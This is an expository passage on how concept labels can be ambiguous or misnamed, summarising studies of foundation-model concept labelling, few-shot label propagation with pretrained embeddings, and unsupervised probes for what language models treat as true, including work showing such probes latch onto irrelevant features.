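In *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?*, Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025) compared such labels with expert annotations. They tested CLIP, which scores how well an image matches a text; Grounding DINO, which locates objects described in words; and LLaVA-Phi3, which answers questions about images. The three datasets contain images of computer-generated objects (Shapes3d), celebrity faces (CelebA) and birds (CUB). Each cell gives precision, the share of a model's positive answers that are correct, followed by recall, the share of true cases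 it finds.

| Model | Shapes3d | CelebA | CUB |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.32 / 0.30 | 0.58 / 0.65 | 0.53 / 0.58 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.18 / 0.64 | 0.56 / 0.54 | 0.97 / 0.90 |
| LLaVA-Phi3 | 0.13 / 0.13 | 0.69 / 0.67 | 0.92 / 0.66 |

All three models did badly on Shapes3d, although its concepts are basic, such as colour and shape. Debole and colleagues suspect that the models had learned these words but that the artificial images were too unlike their training data. A label source can thus have learned a concept and still misapply it to a particular set of images. All three models date from 2024 or earlier, so current ones may well do better.

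A mediocre label source can be enough to choose between two relabelings. Suppose it correctly tells a lone pedestrian from a lone red light in 65% of images, and its errors are independent. A majority vote then identifies the right names with a probability of about 94% over 25 images and about 99.9% over 101. More images don't help if the errors are systematic, for instance if the source labels every brake light as a red light. A model that learns its concepts directly from the labels can also learn their errors.

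*Concepts Worth Having* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2026) combines a pretrained model with a small number of expert annotations. The pretrained model turns each image into a vector, so that similar images usually get similar vectors. A Gaussian process, a statistical method that estimates unknown values from nearby known ones, then extends the experts' annotations to the other images. The table gives concept F1 scores. The results in the two middle columns used 340 annotated images, between 0.7% and 7% of the training set.

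| Dataset | Best result from pretrained labels alone | CLIP vectors and 340 images | DINO vectors and 340 images | Ordinary model, all images annotated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes3d | 0.57 | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.99 |
| CelebA | 0.58 | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.77 |
| Skin lesions | 0.42 | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.65 |
| CUB | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.86 |

The DINO column is especially informative because this DINO, unlike Grounding DINO, learned from images without any text. Its vectors can distinguish kinds of birds but don't include names for their features, so all the names came from the experts' annotations. The results were still close to or better than those with CLIP. Pretraining can therefore preserve many of the distinctions that a merger would lose, while a small number of annotations attaches the intended names. But pretraining doesn't replace the annotations, since an ordinary model trained on all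 of them still did better on Shapes3d and CelebA.

The labels of the main task would not have revealed these differences. On Shapes3d, where the task was to detect a red pill-shaped object, one of the models that relied on pretrained labels reached a label F1 of 0.96 but a concept F1 of only 0.57.

Language models can fail in a similar way without a fixed rule. Marconato and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Stein and colleagues in which models wrote both the concepts and the program for a task. The models sometimes reached high accuracy with symbols that were poorly connected to the input.

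### Finding "true" inside a language model

*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduced a method for finding out what a language model treats as true. The method uses no information about which answers are correct, only the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true. It has to deal with both relabelings and more serious errors.

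For each yes-or-no question, they gave a language model two versions of the text, one with the answer "yes" and one with "no". A small classifier called a probe reads the model's internal activations and assigns each version a number between 0 and 1, which should be the probability that the answer is true. If p₊ is the number for "yes" and p₋ the number for "no", training minimises the average of

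(p₊ − (1 − p₋))² + min(p₊, p₋)².

The first term is zero when the two numbers add up to 1. The second prevents the probe from always outputting one half. The total is zero only if one number is 1 and the other is 0.

A probe that gives every true answer a 1 and every false answer a 0 has zero loss, but so does a probe that does the opposite. The loss therefore can't determine which output means "true". This is the same ambiguity as in the flipped XOR model. If the probe has found truth up to this flip, one question with a known answer is enough to identify which output means "true". In their evaluation, Burns and colleagues scored the probe both ways and kept the better result. Across six models and ten datasets, the method was on average about four percentage points more accurate than asking the models directly.

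The sign is only a small part of the ambiguity. For each question, the probe can reach zero loss with either (1, 0) or (0, 1). A probe that can compute any function can therefore fit ten questions with any of 2¹⁰ = 1,024 patterns. One of these matches the truth and another is its exact opposite. Knowing the answer to one question still leaves 512 patterns. Burns and colleagues used a linear probe, which can't always produce every pattern, so whether it finds truth depends on which features are easy to read from the activations.

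In *Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved that a probe can reach zero loss with any yes-or-no feature of the questions. They also showed probes learning unintended features in practice. In one experiment, they added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about film reviews, and probes often learned which word was there instead of whether the review was positive. In another, the prompt included the opinion of a character called Alice, and the probes tended to predict her opinion.

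Reversing the sign doesn't help such a probe, because neither "Banana" nor "Shed" means that a review is positive. A single known answer could hide the failure, since one of the two signs always matches it. With ten known answers, a feature unrelated to the truth that splits the questions evenly has only a 1 in 512 chance of matching all of them with one of the signs. Ten answers can therefore expose the wrong feature, but finding the right one requires more training or a different probe.

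Some wrong features are much harder to expose than a random word. A probe that has learned what most people believe will agree with the truth on most questions. Checking it against known answers can reveal the difference only on questions that most people get wrong, so whoever supplies the answers must get those questions right.
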